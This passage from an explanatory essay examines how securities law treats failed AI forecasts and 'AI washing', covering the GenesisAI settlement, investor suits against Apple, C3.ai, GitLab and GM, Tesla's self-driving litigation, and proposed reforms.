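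The penalty was small and came late. SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) describes a settlement under which Cheishvili would pay about $109,000 without admitting the allegations. The settlement still needed a court's approval when the SEC announced it in August 2026. The company had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors, and Cheishvili had made about $51,000 by selling some of his own shares. Someone facing the same gain and payment would come out ahead on average if the chance of getting caught were below 47%, ignoring salary, legal fees and damage to reputation. The SEC acted almost seven years after the forecast first appeared, after the company had stopped developing its products.

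### Investors who sue over AI claims

Investors filed about 16 class actions over AI in 2025, roughly 8% of that year's federal securities class actions, according to *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud* (Polek, 2026). A class action combines many investors' claims into one suit, which makes small losses worth pursuing.

In some of these suits, plaintiffs allege that a company whose product was late had misrepresented the product's condition when promoting it. In June 2025, Apple shareholders sued over a more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri, which the company had advertised and then delayed. They alleged that Apple had no working prototype when it promoted the features. If that were true, Apple's promised date would have misled investors from the start.

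Other suits have little to do with what AI can do. Investors sued C3.ai in August 2025 after disappointing sales, alleging that the company had played down how much its chief executive's poor health affected the business. A researcher who counted every suit against an AI company as AI washing would overstate how often investors accuse companies of exaggerating their technology.

In August 2025, a judge dismissed a suit by investors in the software company GitLab over statements such as "we already have 14 AI features available to our customers". That claim is specific enough to check, but the investors also had to show that it was false or misleading. The judge found that they hadn't, and that the challenged statements were either puffery or forward-looking.

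General Motors also defeated an investor suit over statements about the technology of its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. A Michigan judge dismissed the remaining claims against the company and its officers, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026) by Paul, Weiss, the law firm that represented General Motors.

### Tesla's self-driving forecasts

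Musk has missed dates he set for self-driving cars, some by years, and this has given courts an unusually good chance to decide when a failed AI forecast is fraud. So far, no court has treated a missed date as fraud.

The main investor suit covered statements from 2019 to 2023 about the technology's safety, its abilities and when cars would drive themselves. The district judge dismissed the suit, holding that the safe harbour protected the statements about dates. In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal for different reasons. It found that at least four of the eight statements about dates were clearly opinions, and that the investors hadn't adequately alleged that Musk disbelieved them. The claims about the other date statements failed because later events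 couldn't show that a forecast was false when Musk made it.

The investors used Tesla's correspondence with California's motor vehicle department to try to show that the company told regulators something different from what Musk told the public. Such a comparison can reveal strategic misstatement. The judges were unconvinced because Tesla had told the regulators only that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", not that his dates were impossible.

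The judges ruled that Musk's financial motive did not establish an intent to deceive, even combined with the other evidence. He had sold many of his shares, but only after the news that supposedly revealed the truth, and he needed cash to buy Twitter. The judges also counted Tesla's repeated warnings of possible delays in its favour. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the judges refused to reconsider it, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

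Shareholder Denise Morand filed a second investor suit in Texas in August 2025, covering statements from April 2023 to June 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Musk Sued by Shareholders Over Robotaxi Claims* (2025). In April 2026, Tesla asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" in California, according to Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al*. The judge appears not to have ruled on that request.

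Drivers have also sued over Tesla's advertised claim that cars sold since October 2016 had the hardware for full self-driving. Because this claim is about the present, it should be easier to prove than a missed date. But on 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the buyers couldn't sue as a class, because many may never have seen the web page that made it. The court didn't decide whether the claim was true, and the case continues. Ehsan (2026) notes in *Tesla Just Won in Court* that few people will hire a lawyer to recover the price of a software package.

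In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving its driving software and ordered it to pay about $243 million, the largest payment a court has ordered in any of these Tesla disputes. The case was about a death and an injury, not investors or a failed forecast. Tesla said it would appeal.

### How the law shapes what forecasters say

A founder talking to investors takes less legal risk by exaggerating what the company's AI will do than by exaggerating what it does now. It is much safer to say "Our AI will replace 500 workers by 2029," especially with a warning attached, than to say "Our AI replaces 500 workers," which someone can check today. The forecast may excite investors just as much. If prosecutors have made companies more careful about describing current products, some of the exaggeration may have moved into forecasts. Researchers could test this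 by checking whether statements about future AI use replaced statements about current use after the 2024 cases.

Private companies have less legal protection than listed ones but probably face fewer lawsuits. They can't use the 1995 safe harbour, though courts may still excuse a forecast with adequate warnings under an older doctrine. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) explains that this doctrine covers both public and private companies. In practice, having few investors protects private companies. Thousands of people can trade on an interview with the head of a listed company the same day, but most viewers of a private company's interview can't buy its shares, so they have no investment loss to sue over. The large funds that can buy usually inspect the business themselves. GenesisAI was unusual because it sold shares to thousands of small investors.

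Forecasts of slow progress can also bring liability. Rule 10b-5 protects sellers of securities as well as buyers, so a company that lied that its AI was worthless before buying back its own shares could be sued by the people who sold them. But a sceptic who sells newsletters, or a charity that raises money by warning of catastrophe, isn't selling securities. Other fraud laws may apply to them, but not to their honest opinions.

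### Should wrong dates cost more?

The main argument for leniency is that honest people would stop publishing forecasts if every mistake could lead to a lawsuit. Suppose a chief executive thinks a product has a 50% chance of being ready by 2028 and a 95% chance by 2032. If the law punished missed dates but not early deliveries, she would announce 2032 or nothing. The penalty would therefore bias published forecasts toward late dates instead of early ones.

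IPOs offer some evidence that forecasts do disappear. The law professor Amanda Rose told the SEC that excluding IPOs from the safe harbour has eliminated nearly all public forecasts by managers at that stage, and that this hurts investors. Investors can still find forecasts elsewhere, but the people making them may not have less to gain. Banks that had helped sell SpaceX's shares, for example, published revenue forecasts for 2030 less than a month after its IPO.

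The argument for tightening the law is that current rules also protect people who don't believe their own forecasts. Investors usually have to describe convincing evidence of deception before a court will let them demand internal documents. But those documents, such as a private schedule that contradicts the public one, may be the only good evidence. Tesla's investors lost before they could demand such documents, so the court never compared Musk's dates with a full set of the company's internal forecasts.

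Most current proposals focus on disclosure. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that the SEC is examining what AI companies tell investors. It also reports that SEC staff said in 2024 they would consider whether claims about AI's prospects had a reasonable basis. An advisory committee has also recommended that companies define what they mean by AI. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing* describes a proposal by Ilan Strauss and colleagues for clearer guidance, AI incident reporting and more enforcement. These measures would make claims easier to check but would not reveal what executives privately predict.

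A narrower reform would remove the safe harbour from any forecast that the speaker knew to be false, even if it came with good warnings. Honest mistakes would stay protected, so the reform should discourage few honest forecasters, although some would still worry about the cost of defending themselves. It would not affect executives who sincerely believe the forecasts that benefit them. Holding them liable would require a negligence standard like the one in the GenesisAI case, and courts would then have to decide which AI forecasts are unreasonable. In 2025, many experts would have called it unreasonable to forecast a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026.
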